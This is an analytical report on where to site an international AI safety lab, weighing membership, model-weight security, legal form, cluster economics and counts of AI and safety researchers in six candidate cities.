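# Choosing a site for an international AI safety lab: talent, visas, cost, law and distributed staffing

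## What an international AI safety lab would be and what must be decided about its place

An international AI safety lab would be a publicly funded research institution, run by several states, that does technical work on making advanced AI safe. None exists as of December 2026, though some governments have national institutes that test AI models, and the large AI companies have safety teams. Researchers and politicians have proposed one repeatedly since the late 2010s, often under the name "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European states founded near Geneva in 1954.

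Anyone who took up the proposal would soon have to decide where to put the lab. London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Zurich, Paris, Montreal and Singapore are obvious candidates. The choice depends on what the lab is for, because different versions of the proposal need quite different things from a city.

### What the lab would do

The lab's researchers would work on overlapping problems. Alignment means training an AI system to reliably do what its developers and users intend. Evaluation means measuring what a model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks, and how it tends to behave. Control means limiting the damage when a model does not behave as intended, for instance by monitoring its actions or shutting it down.

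*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes such a lab, called the "AI Safety Project" and modelled on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion experiment in southern France. It would have large amounts of computing power, its own engineers, and access to the leading companies' models under negotiated agreements. It would recruit leading experts, including people who would not otherwise work on safety. The economic argument for funding it jointly is that safety research is a public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid, so companies and states acting alone tend to fund too little of it.

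Much about the lab's location depends on what access to models it needs. A trained model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its responses, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. A company can also keep the weights to itself and let outsiders query the model on the company's computers through an application programming interface (API). Ho and colleagues think that API access is enough for designing evaluations and for red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, requires the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive models. Whether the lab must guard secret weights therefore depends partly on which research it chooses to do.

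A national AI safety institute (AISI) does some of the same work, but it belongs to one government. The first AI Safety Summit, in 2023, ended with the announcement of what the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* calls a "global hub" in Britain for testing new kinds of AI. Chatham House, a London policy institute, credits that summit and the next one, in Seoul, with the creation of national institutes in the UK, the US, Japan and Canada. Some institutes have since replaced "safety" with "security" in their names. Other governments can cooperate with such an institute, but they do not appoint its director or vote on its budget.

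Regulators and inspectorates make rules or check that others follow them. Ho and colleagues give this job to a separate "Advanced AI Governance Organization", which would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. Inspectors need a legal right to enter data centres much more than they need a research community nearby.

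The name "CERN for AI" causes confusion mostly because many people use it for joint projects to build frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaigning non-profit, uses it for a scientific megaproject that would centralise frontier training runs in one facility, with a separate agency to supervise how the models leave it. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, recommends exploring a merger of frontier efforts into a single highly secure project, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a blueprint for a European institution that would build trustworthy systems. A safety lab would study frontier models without trying to build the next one, which makes it cheaper and easier to site but dependent on companies for the models it studies.

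### Where the proposal came from

The idea of an international AI lab began as a proposal to improve what AI could do, rather than to make it safer. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an international mission, modelled on CERN, to teach machines to read. His New York Times article, reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, argued that university labs were too small for such a complex problem and that corporate labs, which had to consider quarterly reports, would focus on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. OpenAI, one of the larger "open" efforts at the time, had about 50 staff.

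Private companies have since built machines that can read. This weakens the 2017 argument, which rested on too low an estimate of what companies would do once there was money in it. The later version is less affected. In October 2023 Marcus wrote that the original proposal had not been about AI safety as such, and called for a "CERN for AI safety" because some problems are too complex for individual labs and not profitable enough for large companies. Safety fits that description better than reading did, though companies do have some commercial reason to sell safe models. The European research network CLAIRE uses the name for a different proposal. Its *CERN for AI*, part of its programme since 2018, is a plan for publicly owned AI infrastructure and research to support European excellence.

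Ho and colleagues published their outline of the AI Safety Project in July 2023. They expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, and wanted broad membership in the long run so that developers everywhere would recognise its results. They were not sure the project was a good idea. Researchers with access to a company's models might copy the weights, clone a model from its outputs or work out how to replicate it, so companies might refuse to grant enough access. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the places where frontier AI is made, although they may learn most there and their advice may matter most.

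Chatham House took up the same question after the 2024 Seoul summit and added arguments for and against a lab. In favour, it argued that a public lab could compare models from several companies, which no single company can do, and supply shared goods such as benchmarks and auditing tools. The lab would also give researchers an alternative to working for a large technology firm. A treaty could also protect it, as CERN's founding convention does by providing direct contributions from governments and exemptions from some laws of the states where CERN operates, known as privileges and immunities. Chatham House thinks these insulate CERN from political pressure in a way no national laboratory can match.

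One argument against an international lab is that big scientific collaborations run late and over budget, though computing hardware is modular and a lab could add it faster than physicists can build an accelerator. Another is that technical research addresses only part of the problem, since some harms appear only when people put a system to a particular use. Chatham House shares the worries about access and about distance from the companies. It adds that large firms might capture the institution, and that tension between the United States and China makes any new international body harder to found than it was after the Second World War.

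Several of these objections are partly about geography. One is the lab's distance from the companies, for which Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, so that a safety researcher at a company could also hold a post at the lab. This is easy to arrange if the two offices are in the same city and rather hard if they are nine time zones apart. Dual appointments therefore favour London and the Bay Area, but the worry about rivalry between great powers counts against at least the Bay Area.

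Until recently this was a discussion among researchers and policy institutes, but in September 2026 heads of government took up a related idea. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, was signed by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

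That institution would be an oversight body. The leaders did not propose a lab, though they did call for countries in all regions to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, which a joint lab could help provide. The list of signatories still matters to the choice of site, because Canada and Singapore are the only candidate host countries of the six that appear on the Finnish president's list. Stanciuc reported that the US, the UK and France had not signed by the following day, and neither had China, Japan or India. Although Britain had not signed, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke that same week of wanting to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency.

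France and the UK did sign the next text, published by the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed it on 9 November. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of testing methods and results, and closer technical cooperation, with a role for the existing international network for AI measurement and evaluation. The developers among them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, undertook to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A future lab could build on that promise, but it is loose, and Google and Meta did not sign. Later in November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief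 urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Governments are interested in international institutions for AI, but so far they have put their effort into standards, testing and oversight, and none of these texts commits anyone to pay for a laboratory.

### The objection that enforcement is the bottleneck

Some advocates of binding limits on AI would say that the governments have their priorities right. They think the world lacks political will and enforcement, and that more research will not supply either. A lab with no power over developers could publish excellent methods that developers were free to ignore. Negotiating its founding would also use up diplomatic attention that ought to go first to a treaty with red lines (limits no developer may cross) and then to an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. Recent events lend this view some support. *AI firms sign Macron's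 Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when companies signed the Paris text, the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth.

The natural reply is that enforcers need something to enforce. Suppose states agree to meet whenever a model crosses a capability threshold. Nobody can tell that a model has crossed it without a test that measures the capability reliably, and the test will need revising as models change. The Paris signatories want evaluation methods that "keep pace" with frontier models, and this is a research task without an end date. Similarly, a rule that developers must make a model safe before releasing it presupposes that somebody knows how. If nobody does, the only way to comply is not to release the model. (Some of the critics would be content with that.)

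This reply seems right, but it shows only that enforcement depends on research. It doesn't show that an international lab is the best place for that research, which national institutes and their network might manage, or that the lab should come before the treaty. Chatham House expects a CERN-like body to complement regulation, not replace it. If so, the disagreement is mostly about which should come first and how to divide scarce money and attention. The objection still affects where the lab should be. If inspectors are to rely on the lab's tests, the states under inspection have to trust those tests, which will be harder if the lab is on a rival's territory.

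### The six candidates and the three decisions

London has Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. The San Francisco Bay Area has OpenAI and Anthropic, so a lab there would be closest to the developers of the models it studied. Zurich has ETH Zurich, one of Europe's strongest technical universities, and is in a neutral country with long experience hosting international organisations. Paris has Mistral AI, many mathematicians, and a government that has taken on a convening role in AI safety. Montreal has Mila, the research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and a national government that signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration. Singapore, the only candidate in Asia, maintains working relations with both Washington and Beijing.

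Founders have to settle three things about place, and each affects the others.

The most visible choice is the city, and with it the host state, meaning the country where the lab has its seat or a site. Much of the case for the better-known cities is that they are talent clusters, places where many researchers in one field work for different employers close together. A cluster makes hiring easier, but those employers compete for the same people, so the lab has to pay competitive salaries. The host state's laws determine which foreigners the lab can bring in and what technology it can share with them.

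Member states must also choose the lab's legal form. They can create it by treaty as an intergovernmental organisation, with its own legal personality, and agree with the host state on its exemptions there. They can instead set up a foundation or company under the host's ordinary law, which is likely to be quicker but leaves the lab more exposed to that country's politics. Ho and colleagues note that CERN and ITER are intergovernmental but that an AI Safety Project need not be, and would benefit from expertise in companies and civil society. A city that is a weak candidate under ordinary law, perhaps because of strict visa rules, may be a stronger one if the host state will grant exemptions by treaty.

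The remaining decision is whether to have one site or several. On a single campus, nearly all researchers work in one place. A hub-and-spoke lab has a main site and smaller branches in other cities. With remote staffing, people work from wherever they live and meet in person only periodically. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) asked speakers at a debate on the "CERN for AI" a similar question, whether the goal is a centralised facility, a distributed network or a cooperative funding mechanism. Branches can make the choice of city matter less, since a lab with its seat in Zurich might keep an office in San Francisco. They also add legal work, because each branch brings in another host state.

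### Why members and secrets come first

Decisions about which states will be members and whether the lab will hold secret models can rule out some cities before any are scored on talent and cost.

In the easiest case, a group of friendly states founds a lab that works with openly available models and through companies' APIs. All six places remain possible, including remote staffing, and the founders can reasonably choose among them based on talent, visas and salaries. If the same states give the lab the secret weights of a current frontier model, it needs a guarded building, so researchers can no longer do all of their work from home. Every branch that holds a copy is another place from which someone could steal the weights. The host state's export controls, which require a licence before certain technology may go to certain countries or people, may also determine which of the lab's own staff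 can work with the weights. A city's excellent researchers are less useful to the lab if many of them are not allowed that access.

Membership can restrict the choice of site just as much. If the founders want both the United States and China to take part, each must be willing to send scientists and money to the host country, which makes the Bay Area very hard to defend. If the founders also want the lab to have access to secret model weights, there may be no suitable site, because a company or government that would otherwise trust the lab with a secret model is unlikely to do so if both countries are members. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership as one way to protect models, but this conflicts with the broad membership they hope for in the long run.

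A lab can change its membership more easily than its location. CERN's council, for example, suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, within weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Founders might therefore begin with a few allies and admit other states later, which is roughly the path that Ho and colleagues describe. But a lab that chooses its city to suit its first members will still be there when it invites others, so founders who hope for wider membership need to ask at the outset whether the states they want later would join a lab there.

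## What researchers gain from working in a large cluster

Most people assume without argument that a lab should go where the researchers already are. Economists have discussed the gains from being near others in the same field, which they call agglomeration effects, since Alfred Marshall wrote about them in 1890. A large cluster might make it easier for a safety lab to hire, let its staff pick up ideas from people at other employers, and offer jobs to researchers who leave and to their partners. The evidence on jobs is fairly good, but the evidence on ideas is weaker than it looked a few years ago.

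### Hiring and the next job

Neffke, Otto and Hidalgo (2018) quote Marshall on the owner of an isolated factory, who may have plenty of general labour nearby but still lack one special skill. A skilled workman who loses his job there "has no easy refuge". Like the factory owner, a lab in a city with few AI employers could hire good programmers, but perhaps nobody who had already run control experiments on a large model.

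Moretti and Yi (2024), in *Size Matters*, describe a standard model of this problem, in which each worker's skills and each job's requirements are points on a circle. A worker with skills at point x, in a job at point y, produces

output = α − β|x − y|

where α is the output of a perfect match and β is the loss for each unit of distance between the two. A larger pool helps because it is more likely to contain someone close to the job. Suppose the circle is one unit round and the candidates stand at equal intervals. With 10 candidates, the nearest one to a random vacancy is 0.025 units away on average, and with 100 candidates only 0.0025. Going from 10 to 100 therefore saves 0.0225β per hire, and going from 100 to 1,000 saves a tenth of that. On this model a lab gains a good deal by choosing a middling cluster over a town with almost no AI researchers, but rather little by choosing the largest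 cluster over a middling one.

Moretti and Yi tested whether larger labor markets help job seekers by following 423,000 American workers who lost their jobs when 120,000 firms closed between 2011 and 2017. Able people may gather in big cities, which would make those cities look better for job seekers than they are, so they compared people in the same commuting zone (an area within which people travel to work) whose industries there differed in size. Before the closures, workers from larger and smaller markets had similar employment and earnings. Afterwards, college graduates from a market at the 90th percentile of size were about 11 percentage points more likely to find work within a year than those from a market at the 10th percentile. They were also about 25 percentage points less likely to move to another area, and their new jobs lasted longer.

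Having other employers nearby matters when a lab has to persuade people to move abroad. Anyone considering a job at a new institution whose budget depends on several parliaments will want to know what happens if it closes. In London or the Bay Area, they can apply to another local company, provided their visa lets them change employer.

The evidence on partners is weaker. Moretti and Yi found that the spouses of displaced workers also did better in larger markets, where their employment rose more over the following year. But those couples already lived in the city, so the finding doesn't show whether a large cluster persuades two-career couples to move there. It plausibly helps when both are researchers.

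### Do people produce more in a bigger cluster?

A lab might also hope that its researchers would do better work in a large cluster than they would elsewhere. The best-known estimate comes from Moretti (2021), *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, which uses data on 109,846 inventors and US patents from 1971 to 2007. A cluster here is one research field in one city, and its size depends on how many other inventors there file patents. After allowing for lasting differences between inventors, Moretti found that an inventor in a cluster 1 percent larger files about 0.07 percent more patents a year (an elasticity of 0.0676).

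Even this small effect can matter, because clusters differ enormously in size. If the relation is causal, an inventor who moves to a cluster ten times larger multiplies their output by 10^0.0676, or about 1.17, so a lab of 100 such people would do the work of 117. Moving to a cluster twice as large would add just under 5 percent.

Inventors who are about to do well may move to big clusters anyway, so their success there may not be due to the cluster. Moretti addressed this problem by studying Rochester, New York, where Kodak dominated high-tech research. As digital photography destroyed the market for film, Kodak shrank and the local cluster shrank with it, though the city's other inventors had done nothing to cause this. Moretti found that the output of inventors outside both Kodak and photography fell relative to that of inventors in other cities. This suggests that cluster size affects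 output, but Rochester is only one city, and the loss of its main employer may have hurt the remaining inventors in other ways, for instance if suppliers closed or investors lost interest.

Moretti ran two further tests. One followed inventors who changed cities. The other used an instrumental variable (a stand-in for cluster size that local circumstances should not affect) based on changes in the number of inventors in other cities. Wiebe (2026), in a comment with the same title, found errors in both. The study of movers did not use the change in cluster size that comes from moving, and the code built the instrument incorrectly because it did not sort the data by city. After correction, neither test shows a significant effect. Wiebe adds that errors in the data on who moved could also produce the null result for movers, so it does not prove that clusters have no effect.

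The *American Economic Review*, which published the original, has accepted the comment. In a post about it, *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe lists ten problems. None is specific to the Kodak test, though the faulty data cleaning presumably affects that too. One correction reverses the finding on quality. Patents from larger clusters receive fewer citations each, perhaps because big firms file weak patents for use in lawsuits. Another correction makes the link between size and patenting much stronger in large clusters than Moretti reported, which is hard to reconcile with the diminishing returns in the matching model. The basic correlation remains. Wiebe's appendix puts it at 0.0588 on a sample that others can reproduce, so a tenfold increase in cluster size would go with about 14 percent more patents instead of 17.

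*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) provides better evidence that clusters help researchers. It measures how local patenting changes when an inventor from the top 5 percent moves in. Because such inventors go where prospects are good, Murata and Nakajima used differences in state income taxes to predict the moves, assuming that taxes in other states do not directly affect research at the destination. In US patents from 1977 to 2009, each extra arrival raised local patenting by 6 percent. The gain was 4 percent among inventors who had no employer or patent in common with the newcomer.

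A lab could hope for a benefit like that 4 percent when a neighboring company hires a top inventor. But the average commuting zone received one only about every two and a half years, so there is little reason to expect each of the dozens who moved to the Bay Area every year to add another 4 percent. Larger clusters probably make inventors somewhat more productive, but nobody has established by how much, and the 17 percent figure is too uncertain for founders to use in a budget.

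### Eminent colleagues and chance meetings

Founders might choose a city for a few eminent people instead of its thousands of engineers. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, measured how much such people contribute to their colleagues' work. They compared the coauthors of 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly while still active with similar scientists whose own eminent coauthors lived. After a death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

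Hardly any of this effect seems to depend on physical proximity. Coauthors who worked in the same place as the star lost no more than those who worked elsewhere. Shared subject matter was more important, and the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 12 percent. Azoulay and colleagues caution that a university may compensate the people around a star who dies, which could hide a local loss. They also studied only coauthors, and colleagues who never wrote a paper with the star might still have learned a lot from them.

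Chance meetings are more likely to be a benefit that people can get only by being in the same place. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, used smartphone locations to estimate how often workers at different Silicon Valley firms met, and compared this with how often the firms cited each other's patents. People arrange to meet those they want to learn from, so a simple correlation wouldn't show whether meetings lead to citations. They therefore predicted each pair of firms' meetings from those between neighbouring firms in unrelated industries, which reflect things like where people live and drink coffee. They estimate that citations between firms would fall by about 8 percent if there were a quarter fewer meetings, and by about 5 percent if a quarter of office workers stayed at home.

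Citations show that knowledge spread, but they don't measure whether it led to more discoveries. Atkin and colleagues also warn that the effect may be smaller in other technology clusters, since Silicon Valley is known for this kind of mixing. Some exchange happens only over very short distances. *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* examined 251 start-ups that a large American technology hub had assigned to offices at random. Start-ups picked up web technologies from close neighbours, but those more than 20 metres apart on the same floor had no more influence on each other than those on different floors. A lab that pays for a Bay Area location but puts its staff in a guarded building an hour from anyone else may gain very little from being there in this respect.

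### What proximity costs

Researchers in a large cluster can easily find another job nearby, which helps them but makes it harder for a lab to keep them. Direct evidence on poaching from public labs is lacking, but research on firms gives some idea of the competition for staff. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced AI workers' moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10 percent of firms that hired the most took 55.8 percent of these workers in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple led the American network.

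Li and colleagues compared regions, not cities, so their figures can't show that a lab loses more people to nearby companies than to companies overseas. The study of firm closures makes this likely, though, because if people in large markets can change jobs without moving house, a nearby rival's offer is easier to accept.

Pay is easier to document. Quartz (2026) reports that by 2008 high-tech workers in Silicon Valley earned 61 percent more than high-tech workers elsewhere in the country. The figure is old, and some of the premium presumably reflects more able workers. At that premium, a salary budget that employs 100 researchers elsewhere would employ 62, and even if each produced the estimated 17 percent more, they would do the work of about 73. On those numbers, higher output per person cannot justify choosing the Bay Area, so the lab would need to gain something else there, such as people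 it could not hire anywhere else.

The remaining drawback is that a public lab may come to think like the companies around it, even if nobody pressures it to. Its staff would have friends at those companies, go to the same parties and often expect to work there next, so they would have some reason to word a damning evaluation gently.

The evidence that large clusters encourage group-think is poor. According to the newsletter item *AI Hubs Are Few and Far Between*, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has warned that the concentration of American AI in a few cities risks group-think, but a warning doesn't test whether this happens. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also reports that those papers are more insular, but it compares papers by funder, not location. If money matters more than location, a lab in San Francisco with its own secure budget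 might be more independent than one in Zurich that relies on company grants.

### From patents to safety research

Most of these productivity estimates count patents, but a public safety lab would mainly produce papers, tests and code. *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space*, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, is the best guide to how much this difference matters. It studied 9,483 elite life scientists and tracked citations to work done before a move to a new institution. Researchers at the old location cited a departed scientist's papers almost as much as before, but citations in local patents fell. Distance apparently limits the spread of published science less than the spread of commercial know-how.

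*Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025) cites European research suggesting that routine innovations, which rely on unwritten knowledge, mostly benefit the region they come from, while cutting-edge ones spread widely. But *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), which covers 39 million publications from 2000 to 2022, finds that geography and national borders still shape who works with whom and who cites whom.

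There is little research on AI in particular. Vásquez, Sandulli and Gallego Martínez-Alcocer (2026), in *Technological agglomerations and the emergence of artificial intelligence start-up ecosystems in Europe*, call the reasons AI start-ups locate where they do "insufficiently understood". Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues (2026), in *The network advantage*, studied 26 Chinese regions between 2006 and 2020 and found that joint AI papers between regions led to more AI patents. The gains went almost entirely to regions where private firms dominate research and development. So AI knowledge spread through deliberate collaboration at a distance, but turning it into patents, which a safety lab doesn't need to do, took local companies.

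All this suggests that the patent studies overstate what a safety lab would gain from its neighbours' ideas. One important exception is unpublished information, which includes some of what the lab most needs to know, such as how a company trained its newest model or what went wrong in testing. This is more like the trade knowledge behind patents than like academic biology, and people near the companies might well hear of it sooner. But company staff usually owe their employers confidentiality, and a public institution should not depend on what they let slip. Negotiated access and dual appointments are sounder ways to get this information.

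Recruitment is therefore a better reason to choose a large cluster than the informal spread of ideas. But ten thousand engineers who build advertising software add little to the pool of candidates for an interpretability post, so founders should count the safety researchers in each city, and the machine-learning researchers who could move into safety, before they count everyone with "AI" in a job title.

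## How many AI and AI safety researchers each candidate has

No census exists of AI or AI safety researchers, and two estimates for the same country can differ more than tenfold. Nearly all the figures are for whole countries, which hardly matters for Singapore but means founders can only guess how many of Canada's researchers live in Montreal. The broad ranking is still fairly clear. The United States has by far the largest pool of researchers of the six host countries, and only the Bay Area and London have more than a few dozen people at organisations dedicated to technical safety research.

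### Machine-learning researchers at large

The broadest count is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The data come from the company Zeki, which looks for people who have published AI research, deposited data or built new models. HAI calls them "authors and inventors", and the United States had 220,520 of them in 2025. Switzerland has the most per 100,000 inhabitants of any country, at 110.5, just ahead of Singapore at 109.5. The United States has 64.8.

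A host government could reasonably boast of such a density, but a lab recruits from a number of people, which is

headcount = researchers per 100,000 inhabitants × population ÷ 100,000

Multiplying researcher density by population gives roughly 10,000 researchers for Switzerland, which has about 9.04 million inhabitants, and about 6,600 for Singapore, which has 6.04 million. Together the two countries have 7.5 percent of the American total. HAI gives no figure for the Bay Area, but if only a tenth of American researchers lived there, it would have 22,000, still more than Switzerland and Singapore combined.

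Zeki defines AI talent broadly. Only 42 percent of the Americans it counts have a doctorate (the British share is 51 percent), and many work on medical applications or general software. The research-data company Digital Science finds 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States and 51,000 in China, according to the Chinese news report *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (凤凰网, 2026). Its American figure is about a sixteenth of Zeki's. Zeki does not cover China, so HAI's statement that the United States has the most AI talent leaves out the country's main rival.

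Conference papers are a narrower measure and probably a better guide to research ability. Most counts use NeurIPS, one of the field's largest and most selective conferences. The Economist counted first authors at NeurIPS 2025 by the country where they work, and the bank MUFG has reproduced the results. The first author usually did most of the work on the paper.

| Host country | Stanford HAI: AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 inhabitants | MUFG: NeurIPS first authors, 2025 |
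|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 64.8 | 1,810 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 49.6 | 230 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76.2 | 140 |
| France | 18,820 | 27.5 | 103 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110.5 | 129 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 109.5 | 157 |

Canada has nearly five times as many authors and inventors as Singapore, but fewer NeurIPS first authors. Switzerland also has fewer authors and inventors than France but more NeurIPS first authors. Singapore and Switzerland therefore compare better when researchers are defined more strictly, though both remain far behind the United States.

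It makes little difference whether one counts first authors or everybody. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* counts every author of every paper, and its first seven countries are in the same order. (Its totals are not headcounts, since a person with 25 papers appears 25 times.)

A bigger problem is that conference counts miss people who don't publish. HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or the size of the training data for several of their largest systems. They presumably also let their staff publish less, so NeurIPS counts probably understate the number of researchers in the Bay Area and, to a lesser extent, London. Counts of finished models give some idea of where the unpublished experience is. HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and one each from the United Kingdom, France and Canada. It credits Google DeepMind's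 models to Google, so the British figure may be too low.

Online job profiles, which Li and colleagues used to trace moves between firms, include engineers who never write papers, but they depend on how people describe themselves. None of these measures shows how many people would be willing to work on safety, or to take a public salary for it.

### Who is moving where

Net migration of AI researchers and developers to the United States, meaning arrivals minus departures, has fallen 89 percent since 2017 and 80 percent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI. HAI misleadingly describes this as a drop in the number of people moving there. Net migration can fall sharply while many people still arrive, if enough others leave. HAI also charts arrivals and departures separately. Both have fallen, and HAI finds that researchers everywhere increasingly stay within their own country or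 region.

The American net gain fell from a peak of 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. These are 12-month averages, apparently of people per month, so the gain for all of 2025 would be about 312 people, or 0.14 percent of the American total. American visa policy probably contributed to the decline. But at this scale, weaker immigration will take a long time to noticeably shrink a Bay Area lab's hiring pool.

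On the same reading, the United Kingdom gained 62 people in 2025, more than any of the other 20 countries in the data except the United States. Switzerland gained three and France one, while Singapore lost 31 and Canada 85. These numbers are too small to be a good basis for ranking cities, because a single company opening or closing an office could reverse them.

The general decline in movement matters more. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that 42 percent of top researchers at NeurIPS 2022 worked outside their own country, down 13 percentage points from 2019. The think tank MacroPolo has since closed, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* continued its series in September 2026. It traced more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025, treating the country of a person's first degree as their origin. It found that 89 percent of researchers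 of American origin work in the United States, while only 60 percent of those of European origin work in Europe.

The natural recruits for a lab in London, Paris or Zurich are therefore Europeans who have gone abroad and might like to come home. Such a lab would probably attract few Americans, since hardly any leave the United States. A lab that wants many American researchers probably needs an office there.

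Carnegie also reports a net American gain of 2,145 researchers. HAI's figure is 312, but it covers a single year, whereas Carnegie's adds up moves over whole careers by comparing where people took their first degree with where they work now.

Its comparisons over time also need some caution. Earlier editions used a small random sample, while the new one covers about 40 percent of all authors. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), these are the people whose full career histories Carnegie could reconstruct from their profiles on OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions. People who fill in their profiles may differ from those who don't.

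### Safety researchers

The number of safety researchers depends even more on definitions. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counts English-language articles on AI safety by the country of their authors' employers. For 2019 to 2024, it found 11,829 articles with an author at an American employer, 2,471 at a British one, 1,486 at a Canadian one and 1,159 at a French one. Singapore and Switzerland are not in the top ten, so each has at most 931, the total for tenth-placed Japan.

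Among highly cited articles, the United States has 1,643, the United Kingdom 313, Canada 209 and Singapore 165. France and Switzerland no longer appear on this list, which ends at 99 articles. If Singapore has at most 931 safety articles, at least 18 percent of them are highly cited, compared with 14 percent for the United States and 13 percent for the United Kingdom.

However, much of this work falls outside what the founders of a safety lab would have in mind. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, an earlier analysis of the same kind of data, found that the prominent research clusters included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, as well as data poisoning (corrupting a model by tampering with its training data).

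A much narrower measure is the number of staff at dedicated organisations. In September 2025, about 600 people worked full-time at these organisations on technical AI safety, and about 500 on policy, governance and other non-technical questions. These totals are sums of rough estimates for 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. The technical list omits most academics and many Chinese groups. It lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, though a member of the center puts the number at about 18. It also lists Apart Research, a largely remote organisation, twice.

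This measure has faults, but it is the only one that allows a comparison of cities, because most of the organisations are clearly based in one place. Assigning staff to their organisation's main office puts roughly 260 of the technical staff in the Bay Area and 120 in London. Montreal has about ten, Zurich has three, and Paris and Singapore have none. The split between the Bay Area and London is approximate because all of Google DeepMind's safety researchers are counted in London, although some work in California. No plausible correction would bring the other four cities close to London.

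If the lab wanted 200 technical researchers, it would need the equivalent of a third of everyone in the 2025 count. That count had been growing by about 21 percent a year. At that rate it would reach about 750 by September 2026, and 200 would still be more than a quarter of the total. Hiring them all from existing safety organisations would mostly move people from one safety job to another, so the lab would have to recruit many of its staff from machine learning at large and train them.

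The main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers from their titles and abstracts. Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text could be retrieved had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. This suggests that most of the growth is coming from people outside the dedicated organisations, and a lab might hire them wherever there is a strong machine-learning department.

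Researchers are much scarcer in some specialities than in others. Of the conference papers, 657 are on interpretability, 457 on alignment training and only nine on control. These counts understate the newest topics, because safety researchers publish much of their work as reports and blog posts. A lab focused on interpretability could probably hire enough researchers in any of the six cities, but a control team would have to recruit from a very small group, most of whom seem to be in the Bay Area or London.

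### The six hubs

City-level data on machine learning in general are hard to find. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three places where cutting-edge research is increasingly being done, but gave no numbers for them. For the other candidates, the best guide is a list of who employs researchers there.

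In the Bay Area those employers include OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, Google and Meta further south, and two universities, Stanford and Berkeley, with more than 400 safety articles each in ETO's data. The region also has many independent safety groups, so someone leaving a lab could choose among a dozen safety employers without moving. METR, which had about 31 technical staff in 2025, measures what frontier models can do without human help. Redwood Research, with about ten, did much of the early work on control. Goodfire and Transluce work on interpretability, and the MATS programme trains newcomers to the field.

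London's largest safety employer is the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that had about 50 technical safety researchers in 2025, more than any other organisation in the count, and another 25 people working on governance. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in the city, and its staff appear on 107 of the conference safety papers, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, had about 19 people. Oxford and Cambridge are each about an hour away by train. However, an international lab in London would be trying to hire from its host government's own institute. The two would need an early agreement on secondments or joint posts to avoid spending public money bidding against each other.

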